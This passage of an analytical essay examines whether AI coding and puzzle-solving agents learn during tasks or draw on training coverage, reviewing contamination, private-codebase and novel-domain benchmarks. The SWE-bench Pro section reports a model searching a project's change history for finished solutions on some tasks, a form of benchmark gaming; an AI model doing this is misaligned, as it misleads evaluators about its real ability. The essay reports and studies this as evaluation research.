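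That conclusion seems reasonable, but the pattern of successes and failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because famous programs, which are more likely to be memorized, may also be larger and harder to rebuild. A test for verbatim memory would also miss a model that remembered a program's overall design but couldn't recite its code. A stronger test would use programs that had never been public. Epoch AI keeps three of the 25 programs private, but its leaderboard uses only two of them, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

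The leaderboard runs offer another safeguard. Agents have to write most programs twice, usually once in Go and once in Ada, a much less common language. An agent can't complete the Ada version just by reproducing Go code, although it can still benefit from remembering how the original program works.

### How much of the rise contamination could explain

If leaked solutions caused the whole drop in Opus 4.6's horizon, despite Anthropic's denial, they had raised it from 7 hours 11 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, or about three-quarters of a doubling. That is a little over two months of progress at METR's estimated pace for models since 2024, one doubling every 89 days. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so the horizon had doubled between seven and eight times by Opus 4.6. Leaked public solutions would account for about a tenth of those doublings for Opus 4.6, which had the largest drop,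 and almost none for most other models.

The estimate assumes that the private tasks stayed private and leaves out any benefit from practice on similar tasks. That benefit could be much larger than the estimate, but no published analysis measures it for METR's suite. It would not be contamination in the narrow sense, and the more widely a model can apply what it learned from such practice, the more the benefit resembles ordinary training coverage.

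Ruling out contamination doesn't show that a model learns during tasks, because a task with a new answer may require only knowledge the model already has. Agents A and B from the earlier illustration have seen no solutions, so both would pass every contamination test described here and keep their 7.9-hour horizon on new tasks from the same domain.

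## Whether performance holds on private codebases

A model that fixes a new issue in Django still benefits from the material about Django in its training data. It has no such advantage on a company's private billing system, unless the code has leaked, so its scores should be lower there if they depend on familiarity with the codebase.

The test is imperfect because private code is built mostly from publicly known tools and methods. The billing system is probably written in a common language, uses a popular web framework and database, and follows textbook design patterns. In the earlier formula, moving to private code raises *m*, the chance that the model lacks a given piece of knowledge, but leaves it far below 1. The size of the increase depends on the codebase. A young start-up's web application may look much like thousands of public projects, while a bank may run decades-old code in an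 in-house language.

A small drop in performance on private code is hard to interpret. The agent may have learned what it needed from the codebase, or it may have already known most of it. A large drop is more informative if the private tasks are no harder than the public ones.

### Public and commercial code in SWE-bench Pro

The main comparison comes from Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, where Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built SWE-bench Pro. Its 1,865 tasks fall into three sets:

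| Set | Tasks | Source | What Scale AI releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from start-ups | Scores only |

The open-source projects have copyleft licenses, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share their source on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to deter AI companies from training on the code. That is a weak safeguard, because the code is public and outsiders can't check whether a company trained on it. Only the codebases in the commercial set are strictly private.

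The tasks work like those in SWE-bench Verified, but they include new features as well as bug fixes and are generally larger. Scale AI's team excluded tasks that required changing only a few lines, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files.

The table compares scores on public and commercial code from runs with similar settings. The 2025 scores come from Deng and colleagues. Scale AI capped the public runs at 50 turns and $2, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page compares commercial scores with these capped ones. The 2026 scores come from Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* page, where Morph copied them from Scale AI's leaderboards in September. They all use a newer scaffold, mini-swe-agent. The last column uses odds, the number of successes per failure.

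| Model | Year of scores | Public | Commercial | Commercial odds divided by public odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 0.83 |
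| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 0.53 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 0.66 |

Whether the gap between public and commercial scores has narrowed depends on how one measures it. The average gap grew from about 6 percentage points to about 10, but the commercial score rose from 68% to 82% of the public score. Both measures are misleading when overall scores change this much, since a model that scores 5% can't lose 10 points. Comparing the odds of success is fairer, and the average ratio of commercial to public odds barely moved, from 0.63 to 0.66.

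The gap is also small next to the trend in time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons imply that its log-odds of success fell by about 0.7 with each doubling of task length. If the same rate applied to SWE-bench Pro, moving to commercial code in 2026 would have lowered success as much as about 0.6 of a doubling in task length, which is less than two months of progress at METR's estimated pace since 2024. This conversion is rough because the two benchmarks use different tasks.

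Scores on commercial code have risen from 17.8% for the best model in 2025 to 51.5%, but better models don't account for all of the increase. When Scale AI raised the limit to 250 turns and removed the cost cap, Claude Sonnet 4's public score rose from 17.6% to 42.7%, a change larger than the gap between public and private scores for any model in the table. Morph's table compares that 42.7% with the model's 9.1% on commercial code, which makes the drop look about four times as large as in the capped comparison. A similar difference in limits may exaggerate the fall that Morph reports for Claude Opus 4.5, from 45.9% to 23.4%, since Morph doesn't give the turn limits for the commercial runs.

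Newer models have no scores on the commercial set. Morph lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic measured it on the public set with its own scaffold. In September 2026 Scale AI released a revised public set of 642 tasks with stricter rules for running and grading agents, but the revision doesn't cover the commercial set.

### Missing knowledge or harder tasks

The commercial tasks may simply be harder. Deng and colleagues found that every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks on some public projects, while some models solved more than half on others. Suppose success rates vary between codebases with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess. The average success rates of random samples of 11 and 18 codebases would then differ by at least 10 points about 8% of the time, even if private code were no harder on average. All nine models in the table did worse on the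 commercial set, but their results aren't independent because they faced the same 18 codebases.

Faulty tasks could also create a gap between public and commercial scores. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, put the share of broken tasks at about 30%, but it covered only the public set. If the share of impossible tasks were 10 percentage points higher in the commercial set, a model that solves 80% of sound tasks would score 8 points lower there. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after the audit.

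As in SWE-bench Verified, some of these faults give an advantage to models familiar with the project. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole public set, which judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written, sometimes because the tests require an exact class name that the task doesn't give. On private code, a model could only guess such a name, so missing knowledge would lower its score without showing much about its ability to do the work.

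Another flaw may have made the gap look too small. The software containers for SWE-bench Pro included each project's full change history, so an agent could search it for the finished solution. According to Morph, a March 2026 bug report found that Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 21 of 100 tasks when running in mini-swe-agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding similar copying.

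Copying from the history doesn't require knowing the code beforehand, so it would work just as well on private code if those containers also included the history. Opus 4.6 has the smallest gap of the four 2026 models. GPT-5.4, which an audit by the company Datacurve did not flag for copying, has the largest. Two models are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern is a reason not to treat Opus 4.6's small gap as evidence that it learns unfamiliar code well.

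SWE-bench Pro also gives agents much of the local knowledge they would otherwise have to discover. Its tasks come with detailed requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests will call. In a task from Open Library, an online book catalog, the requirements include the internal web address for importing book data. Without these additions, GPT-5's score on the public tasks fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions for using different names. Whatever the cause, an agent given these details has little need to work out a company's conventions.

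Scale AI could answer part of the question with the held-out set, whose tasks are secret but come from public projects. Scale Labs says it will not publish those results on its public leaderboards. A drop in scores on that set would suggest that models had trained on the published tasks. If scores fell only on the commercial set, the likelier cause would be that its code is private or its tasks are harder. To separate those two causes, researchers would need to time newcomers to each codebase on both public and commercial tasks, then compare agents on tasks that take humans equally long.

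### What maintainers know about their own code

An older experiment gives some idea of how much there is to learn about a codebase. METR compared the engineers who maintain its internal code with outside contractors on five issues, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long (Kwa et al., March 2025). One issue required simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer finished it within five minutes, while a contractor took 93 minutes and earned only three-quarters of the marks.

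The AI agents' success rates matched the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The agents failed all 30 attempts at the comment-writing issue. Under the half-life model, an agent with a one-hour horizon should complete 94% of five-minute tasks but only 34% of 93-minute ones. The issue was evidently a long task for the agents, even though it was trivial for someone who knew the code.

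Contractors and models had trouble with different things. Some contractors didn't know DVC, a tool for managing versions of data, or had forgotten how bootstrapping, a statistical technique, works. The models knew the tools and techniques from training but struggled with the wider context of the codebase, which the maintainers had learned by working on the project.

Those early models also relied too much on what they already knew. In another of METR's tasks, the agents had to use a programming interface whose documentation was in a local file. They typically guessed the commands first and opened the file only after an error. Such guesses are often right for public software, but a company's internal interface may not follow any convention the model has seen.

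If the experiment's ratios applied to Claude Opus 4.6, its 12-hour time horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by a maintainer who knew the code. That estimate is probably too low for long tasks, because learning the codebase takes up a smaller share of the total time. A newcomer who needs 90 minutes to get oriented before five minutes of work takes 19 times as long as a maintainer, but the same 90 minutes would add only 4% to a 40-hour project. Large projects usually involve more of the codebase, so the learning time would also grow, though probably not in proportion to the work.

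Five issues are too few for precise conclusions, and the agents tested were from early 2025. Later models can read far more code at once and may understand the context much better. METR still advises interpreting its time horizons as the time tasks take people who are new to the codebase.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The projects were public, so models may have trained on their code, and the slowdown can't be explained by the code being private. More likely, the developers knew their projects so well that explaining a task to an AI and checking its work took longer than doing the task themselves.

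That result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, reports newer data that suggest a material speedup from more recent models. METR also now considers its trial design unreliable, because some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot.

Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six, saving 20% overall. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial to be sure of having AI for them, the trial will show no effect. Because tasks can be left out in this way, METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its raw data showed.

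Many developers now also run several agents at once, so the time from starting a task to finishing it no longer measures the developer's effort. METR is exploring other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

The change from slowdown to speedup shows that models have become more useful to people who know their code well, but not why. The models may understand an unfamiliar project faster, or make fewer mistakes and so need less checking. Developers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, which wouldn't require any change in the models' ability to learn.

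### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

Maintainers also know standards that aren't in the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches as they would review a colleague's work. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it.) The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automated tests.

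Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in human patches that the projects had already accepted, as a baseline. If reviewers approved 70% of those and 35% of the AI patches, for example, METR would treat the AI success rate as 50%. The estimate of about half already includes this correction. daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of the main function among the reasons for rejection. The last two are errors that the tests missed, so unwritten standards don't explain the whole gap.

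The patches were solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks, which many models have partly memorized. A model that has memorized the accepted fix should be more likely to write an acceptable patch, so maintainers of private code might reject even more patches.

The opposite may be true today, because the agents in the study date from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. METR doesn't interpret the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. An agent that kept a maintainer's comments and applied them to its next patch might soon meet the project's standards, but the study didn't test this. The study also found weaker evidence that maintainers' approval of AI patches had improved more slowly than test scores.

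### Newer tests on company code and growing products

Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (September 2026) comes closer to ordinary company work. It uses ten tasks from private production codebases licensed from companies. Each model attempted every task eight times, running in its developer's own scaffold or another commercial coding tool. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, succeeding in 38.8% of its runs, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%.

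In one task, a company's invoices have stopped including tax. Some of its client businesses set their own tax rate, some need a rate from TaxJar, an outside service, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. The agent has to restore the right tax on each invoice and report completed sales to TaxJar.

TaxJar and the programming language TypeScript are public, so training can cover them. The agent has to find out how this company records an exemption and which accounts use the test version of the tax service. Specific Labs describes the change it wants and leaves agents to discover the details from the code and surrounding tools, whereas SWE-bench Pro's requirements would spell out more of them.

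GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 16.2% of Real-SWE runs, compared with the 64.6% that Morph lists for it on public SWE-bench Pro tasks. The comparison can't isolate the effect of private code, because the Real-SWE tasks have no public counterparts and may be much harder. Real-SWE also has only ten tasks, so each one can shift a model's score by up to 10 points.

The improvement between models is more informative because they were all tested on the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 27 of 80 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 13, both using OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Training on these codebases probably doesn't explain the difference, since the code isn't public. Astra may have learned more from the code during the task, known more about the public tools, or made fewer errors.

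Other recent work follows a codebase as it grows. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark from Replit, whose customers build software by giving instructions to an agent. Agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests, about 14 per product. Another agent then runs a set of test plans on each finished product in a browser, and the product passes only if every plan succeeds.

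The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Much of this difference arises because a fully working product must pass every one of its test plans, and products have 32 on average. If failures were independent, a 98% pass rate would produce a fully working product only 52% of the time. Across three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds rose from 3% to 53% on the products whose tasks are public.

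ViBench 2.0 shows that agents are getting better at extending a codebase without breaking it, but it is a weak test of learning unfamiliar code. The products resemble widely used software, and the agent writes the code itself, so it can stick to patterns it knows from training. Because grading happens only at the end, the scores can't show whether the agent handled the fourteenth request better because it had worked on the first thirteen.

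### One agent on one codebase for several weeks

The most useful missing study would give one agent a steady supply of real issues from one company's private codebase for weeks and let it keep notes. A new employee starts out like METR's contractors and gradually becomes more like its maintainers, and researchers could check whether the agent does the same.

Lorica recommends comparing the agent with an identical copy whose memory is wiped between tasks, and that comparison would suit this study. Both would face the same issues in the same order, each starting from the company's current code. If only the agent with notes gradually needed fewer actions or passed review more often, the improvement would come from its notes. A constant advantage from the second issue onward would instead suggest that it had saved a few basic facts, such as how to run the tests, and learned little after that.

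New human hires working through the same issues would show how much there was to learn. If they became five times faster and the agent hardly improved, the agent's main weakness would be continual learning. If neither improved much, the codebase was probably too conventional to test for learning.

Companies that use coding agents daily already have much of the material for such a study in their issue trackers and agent logs. They would also have to keep the model fixed, because updates can change performance partway through, and randomly choose which issues the agent handles with its notes, because developers give agents harder work as they come to trust them.

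## Whether performance holds in unfamiliar domains

A private codebase is not public, but its language and libraries are usually well known. In an unfamiliar domain, the rules or facts a task depends on are rare in or absent from training data. In the earlier illustration, when training covered nothing (*m* = 1), agent A failed every task and agent B kept a horizon of about an hour.

No real test quite reaches *m* = 1. An agent facing an invented game can still use pretrained knowledge that walls block movement and that games usually have a goal.

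### How a new test becomes familiar

A domain can also stop being unfamiliar once a test of it becomes popular. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduces the latest version of Chollet's puzzle tests, describes how this can happen even if the test questions stay secret. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the published format and solve them, keeps the solutions that a program confirms, and trains the model on them. After the model has trained on millions of these puzzles, a secret one will probably resemble something it has practiced.

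The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two versions of its ARC benchmark. Their puzzles are grids of whole numbers, each standing for a color. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or the colors, yet the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta in its reasoning. Its training data evidently included ARC puzzles, although this doesn't show how much they helped.

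The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 ARC-AGI-3 games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so memorizing the public games should help little. But developers can still train on invented games in a similar style, and they have many examples of play to learn from. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that more than a million games have been played.

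### Games without instructions

In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the controls do or how to win. The first level is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, which later levels extend and combine. The games contain no words, numbers or everyday symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games.

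The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game can be solved by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

If that baseline is *h* actions and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for the level is

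*S* = (min(1.15, *h*/*a*))²

The score for a game is a weighted average in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a game has five levels that people complete in 20 actions each. An agent that needs 20, 25, 40 and 80 actions on the first four levels and fails the last scores 22%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent failed levels or that it completed them but used many more actions than people do.

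At launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. METR had estimated its time horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours, yet the foundation designed these games for people to finish in about 20 minutes, and most take only a few minutes. At that point, performance on long software tasks did not carry over to short tasks with unknown rules.

That changed within six months. The table gives scores on the 55 private games for commercial models.

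| Model | Month of score (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |

The July figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the November figures in the last column come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* doesn't specify the setup behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapted one, since *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the model's standard score as 79%. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a special setup to reach 100%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

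### What the agent keeps between moves

The two setups differ in what the model retains as it works. ARC Prize describes the standard setup as a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, this setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

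In July, OpenAI pressed for a change to the ARC-AGI-3 test settings. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action in the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it kept its reasoning and compaction was turned on. ARC Prize replied that its official scores left out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

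Neither feature gives the model any information about the games. They only let it keep what it has already seen and worked out, which makes the gap between the setups a useful test of in-task learning. A model that knew the games from training would lose little when it lost its history. GPT-6 Astra lost a great deal, as the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
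|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapted setup raised the score by more than 60 points even with no reasoning effort, when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably came from keeping the record of earlier moves and their results. In the standard setup, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it writes less in the notes it can keep when it reasons privately.

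Part of the gap may come from execution. An agent that loses its plan halfway through a level has to make a new one, even if it remembers the rules. The adapted runs used 49% fewer tokens on games that both setups solved, which could be because the agent no longer had to rediscover rules or remake plans.

Better memory does not explain most of the improvement between models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on the easier public games was 13.3%. Tripling that gives 40%, still far below what GPT-6 Astra scored on the harder private games two months later.

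### Signs that the model works out the rules

GPT-6 Astra appears to infer the games' rules. In the adapted setup at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, which rules out blind trial and error. ARC Prize had expected that even AI models able to solve the games would need far more exploration than people. It now reports that once a frontier model understands the mechanics, it plays about as efficiently as a person.

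In its notes on one game, the model invented a shorthand for what it had found out: the lengths of several colored mechanisms, the coordinates of the controls that change them, and the order in which to extend or shorten each one. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote a path-finding program for a maze, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols as it met them. Another program checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The instructions included none of these facts about the maze, and the model used them on later levels. This meets the definition of in-task learning given earlier.

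GPT-6 Astra learned from less experience than people needed, but the comparison is less even than it looks from the action counts. An agent can think for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score, while the people in the study earned a bonus for finishing a game but not for using fewer moves. ARC Prize spent about $19,000 on the 99.9% run, or roughly $340 per game, compared with about $13 plus any bonus for each human attempt.

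Earlier models may have had more of this ability than their scores showed. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything it has seen so far, and use it to plan moves. With no change to the weights, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 95.4% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 99%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. People supplied the instructions to form and test hypotheses, but the models had to find the rules of each game themselves. Some of the later improvement in the official scores may therefore come from models following this procedure without being told to.

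### Trouble seeing the board

Early models may also have failed because they couldn't read the grid well. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested this by recreating the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test at launch, needed an average of 29 steps per level in the text versions, compared with 47 for people. The text versions are only rough equivalents of public games that were easier to begin with, but the result suggests the model could infer rules when it could easily read the board.

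The ARC Prize Foundation had concluded the opposite, that perception was not the obstacle. Before launch, it hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games and then tested the scaffolds on the others. On a variant of one game, a scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, and on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation took the first result as proof because the model could solve the game through the same interface. But a scaffold can handle some of the perception for the model. ARC Prize (2026) describes a similar competition entry that converts the game state into Python variables, which a model can search and compare without interpreting a picture.

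If perception was a large part of the problem, the jump from March to September overstates how much models improved at learning. But models would then have been able to learn unfamiliar rules all along, which the strictest version of the coverage explanation denies.

### Practice on similar games

Nobody outside the companies can check whether they trained their models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but the competition shows how much special preparation can raise scores. Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.6% on the fully private games, using an open-source system that runs offline. Its prize-winning June entry used a small open model that played by writing and running Python. Several smaller models without such preparation score between 0.2% and 6% on ARC Prize's results page. A capable model prepared for the format can therefore score high on ARC-AGI-3 without being a frontier model.

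Scores on the same page suggest that skill at one ARC format does not always carry over to the next. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9%, but reached 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The first two models may have done well on ARC-AGI-2 because they were trained on that kind of puzzle. They may also have done poorly on ARC-AGI-3 because they were run without an adapted setup, but the page does not list the setup used for each score.

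Even if an agent had practiced on similar games, its results would still be some evidence of learning, because the rules of a private game would be new and the agent would have to find them while playing. Practice could teach it how to explore this kind of game, such as by trying each key once and watching what moves. In the formula, that would raise *q*, the chance of filling a gap, but perhaps only for puzzle games on a grid. The foundation itself notes that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

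### New knowledge supplied in a text

Agents in ARC-AGI-3 have to discover the rules, while *CL-bench* tests whether a model can learn rules by reading them. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 texts, which average about 10,000 tokens. Experts spent about 20 hours on each text and its tasks. They invented some of the material, such as the laws of a fictional country. For the rest, they altered real documents or used specialist sources too obscure or recent to be in most training data. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks.

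One text is a manual for controlling a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants to send hazardous cargo in gusting wind and asks for a command that skips the safety checks. The manual has no such command, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use one. But its safe alternative left out the airspace request that the manual requires, as well as the drone's number and destination. The response met two of the four criteria and so failed the task.

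*ContextGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks when the developers removed the texts to check that the knowledge was new. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a task counts as solved only if every criterion is met. A model that met each criterion independently 76% of the time would also solve only 0.9% of tasks. Real criteria are not independent, but a model could still know a fair amount of the material and score close to zero.

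The criteria are fair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of about 17,500 of them to the task or its text, most of them to an explicit statement. Missing an explicit statement is often a failure of attention rather than of understanding something new. However, twelve methods for helping models use the text gave only limited gains in the same paper, so the problem was not easy to fix from outside the model.

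The benchmark's most difficult category is closer to ARC-AGI-3. In its 199 tasks, the model must find a pattern or law in data, or reason inside a simulated environment. The ten models that the developers tested solved about 12% of these tasks, roughly six percentage points less than in the other categories. GPT-5.1 scored 31.1% on experimental data and 16.8% on observational data.

Scores also rose little from one model to the next. OpenAI's o3 solved 17.8% of all tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, although METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 was more than two and a half times as long as for o3. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, lower than GPT-5.1. The coverage explanation predicts such small gains in an unfamiliar domain, and they are the best evidence for it among these tests.

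The *CL-bench* evidence is also old. All ten models came out before February 2026, when frontier models still scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. One page that tracks *CL-bench* lists only one newer result, 20.5% for MiniMax M3, which is not a frontier model. A score for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would be much more useful. A score still near 25% would suggest that the progress on ARC-AGI-3 is specific to games, while a far higher one would suggest a broader improvement in learning from context.

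### Rare and invented programming languages

*CL-bench* includes invented programming languages, but it doesn't pose the same problems in a familiar one. A direct comparison would change only the language. If a model can write a sorting program in Python but not in another language, the failure must come from the language rather than the sorting problem.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) takes this approach with five programming languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. One of them, Whitespace, consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Frontier models of early 2026 that scored 85 to 95% on standard coding benchmarks scored between 0 and 11% on equivalent problems in these languages, and solved none above the easiest level. Giving them worked examples or a chance to revise their answers helped little, although a model that learned well from its context should have gained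 something from both.

The drop exaggerates the effect of unfamiliarity because these languages are hard to use even for people who know them. Another of the five, Brainfuck, has only eight commands and no named variables, so a short Python program becomes a long and error-prone sequence of symbols. A model can understand every command and still make a mistake in writing out the sequence. An agent with tools can also avoid the problem, for example by writing a Python program that translates simple instructions into the unfamiliar language.

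A fairer test would use a language that is rare but practical, or an invented one that works like Python with different words and a few different rules. Epoch AI's MirrorCode partly does this by having agents write programs in both Go and the less common Ada. But Ada is still well documented, so success in it shows only that a model can work in a less popular language.

### Time horizons in other domains

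Two further analyses apply METR's method outside its usual tasks. WeirdML, a benchmark by Håvard Tveit Ihle, asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems, such as putting the shuffled pieces of an image back in order. A model writes the training code, sees how well it worked, and can try up to five times. In *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026), Ihle had language models estimate how long people would need for these tasks and found that the time horizon doubled about every five months, from roughly 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

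Both horizons are several times longer than METR's estimates for the same models, which were 3.5 minutes and 12 hours. This is probably because the language models overestimated the human times or because the tasks are less unfamiliar than they look, not because models handle unusual tasks better than ordinary ones. The data are strange, but many papers and tutorials describe the methods for handling them. As with METR's human times, a constant error would not affect the doubling time, but if the overestimates are larger for harder tasks, the true doubling time is longer than five months.

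METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared time horizons using existing benchmarks and rough estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming contests were in the same range as for METR's software tasks, from about 50 to more than 200 minutes, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

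A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is five to seven doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, agents would reach a given horizon in computer use about two years after reaching it in software, if both trends continued. An agent's horizon in one domain is therefore a poor guide to its horizon in another on the same date.

The similar slopes are harder to interpret. When gaps are the only source of failure and an agent rarely lacks what it needs, the earlier formula is approximately

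*H* ≈ τ ln 2 / (*m*(1 − *q*))

If *m* is 50 times larger for computer use than for software, the computer-use horizon is 50 times shorter. If models become better learners and 1 − *q* halves everywhere, both horizons double and their ratio stays the same. If developers instead halve the gaps in software knowledge alone, only the software horizon doubles. Similar slopes are therefore evidence against the idea that progress came only from training on software, but not against coverage in general, since developers also buy training data for other kinds of work. Fewer execution errors could also raise both horizons.

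Most of these domains are familiar ones. Training data contains a great many contest problems and websites, so progress there is weak evidence of learning where training covered nothing. ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant. Its scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months, while the software horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, would have grown about threefold. Part of the reason may be that the games are all of similar difficulty, so a model that passes any of them passes most. But a general gain in learning would be unlikely to raise the scores that much while only tripling the software horizon. Factors more specific to the games, such as practice, better perception or keeping the history, probably contributed much of the difference.

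## Whether agents improve with experience within a task

An agent that learns during a task should get better as it goes. Researchers can look for this by scoring its work at intervals, not only at the end, to produce a learning curve. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks, each starting from a working but deliberately weak program. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with nearly the same average score, 0.66 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Gemini's first saved version already had 84% of its eventual best score, compared with 45% for GPT-5.5. The two resemble agents A and B from the earlier illustration, in that Gemini seems to start with most of what it needs, while GPT-5.5 seems to acquire it during the task.

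The comparison depends on when each agent saved its work. Gemini saved two or three versions per run and compiled its program about seven times before each save, while GPT-5.5 saved about ten versions and rarely compiled. Much of Gemini's trial and error may have happened before the first point on its curve. Scores at fixed times avoid this problem.

A rising score curve doesn't always show that an agent is learning. A model that starts with a higher score has less room to improve, so models should be compared from the same starting score. Luck is harder to deal with, because many studies plot the best score so far, which cannot fall. Suppose an agent submits random answers, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. Its expected best score is 50 after one attempt, 67 after two and 90 after nine, although it learns nothing. A fair test therefore compares one long run with several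 independent short ones that take the same total time.

### Twelve hours on one task

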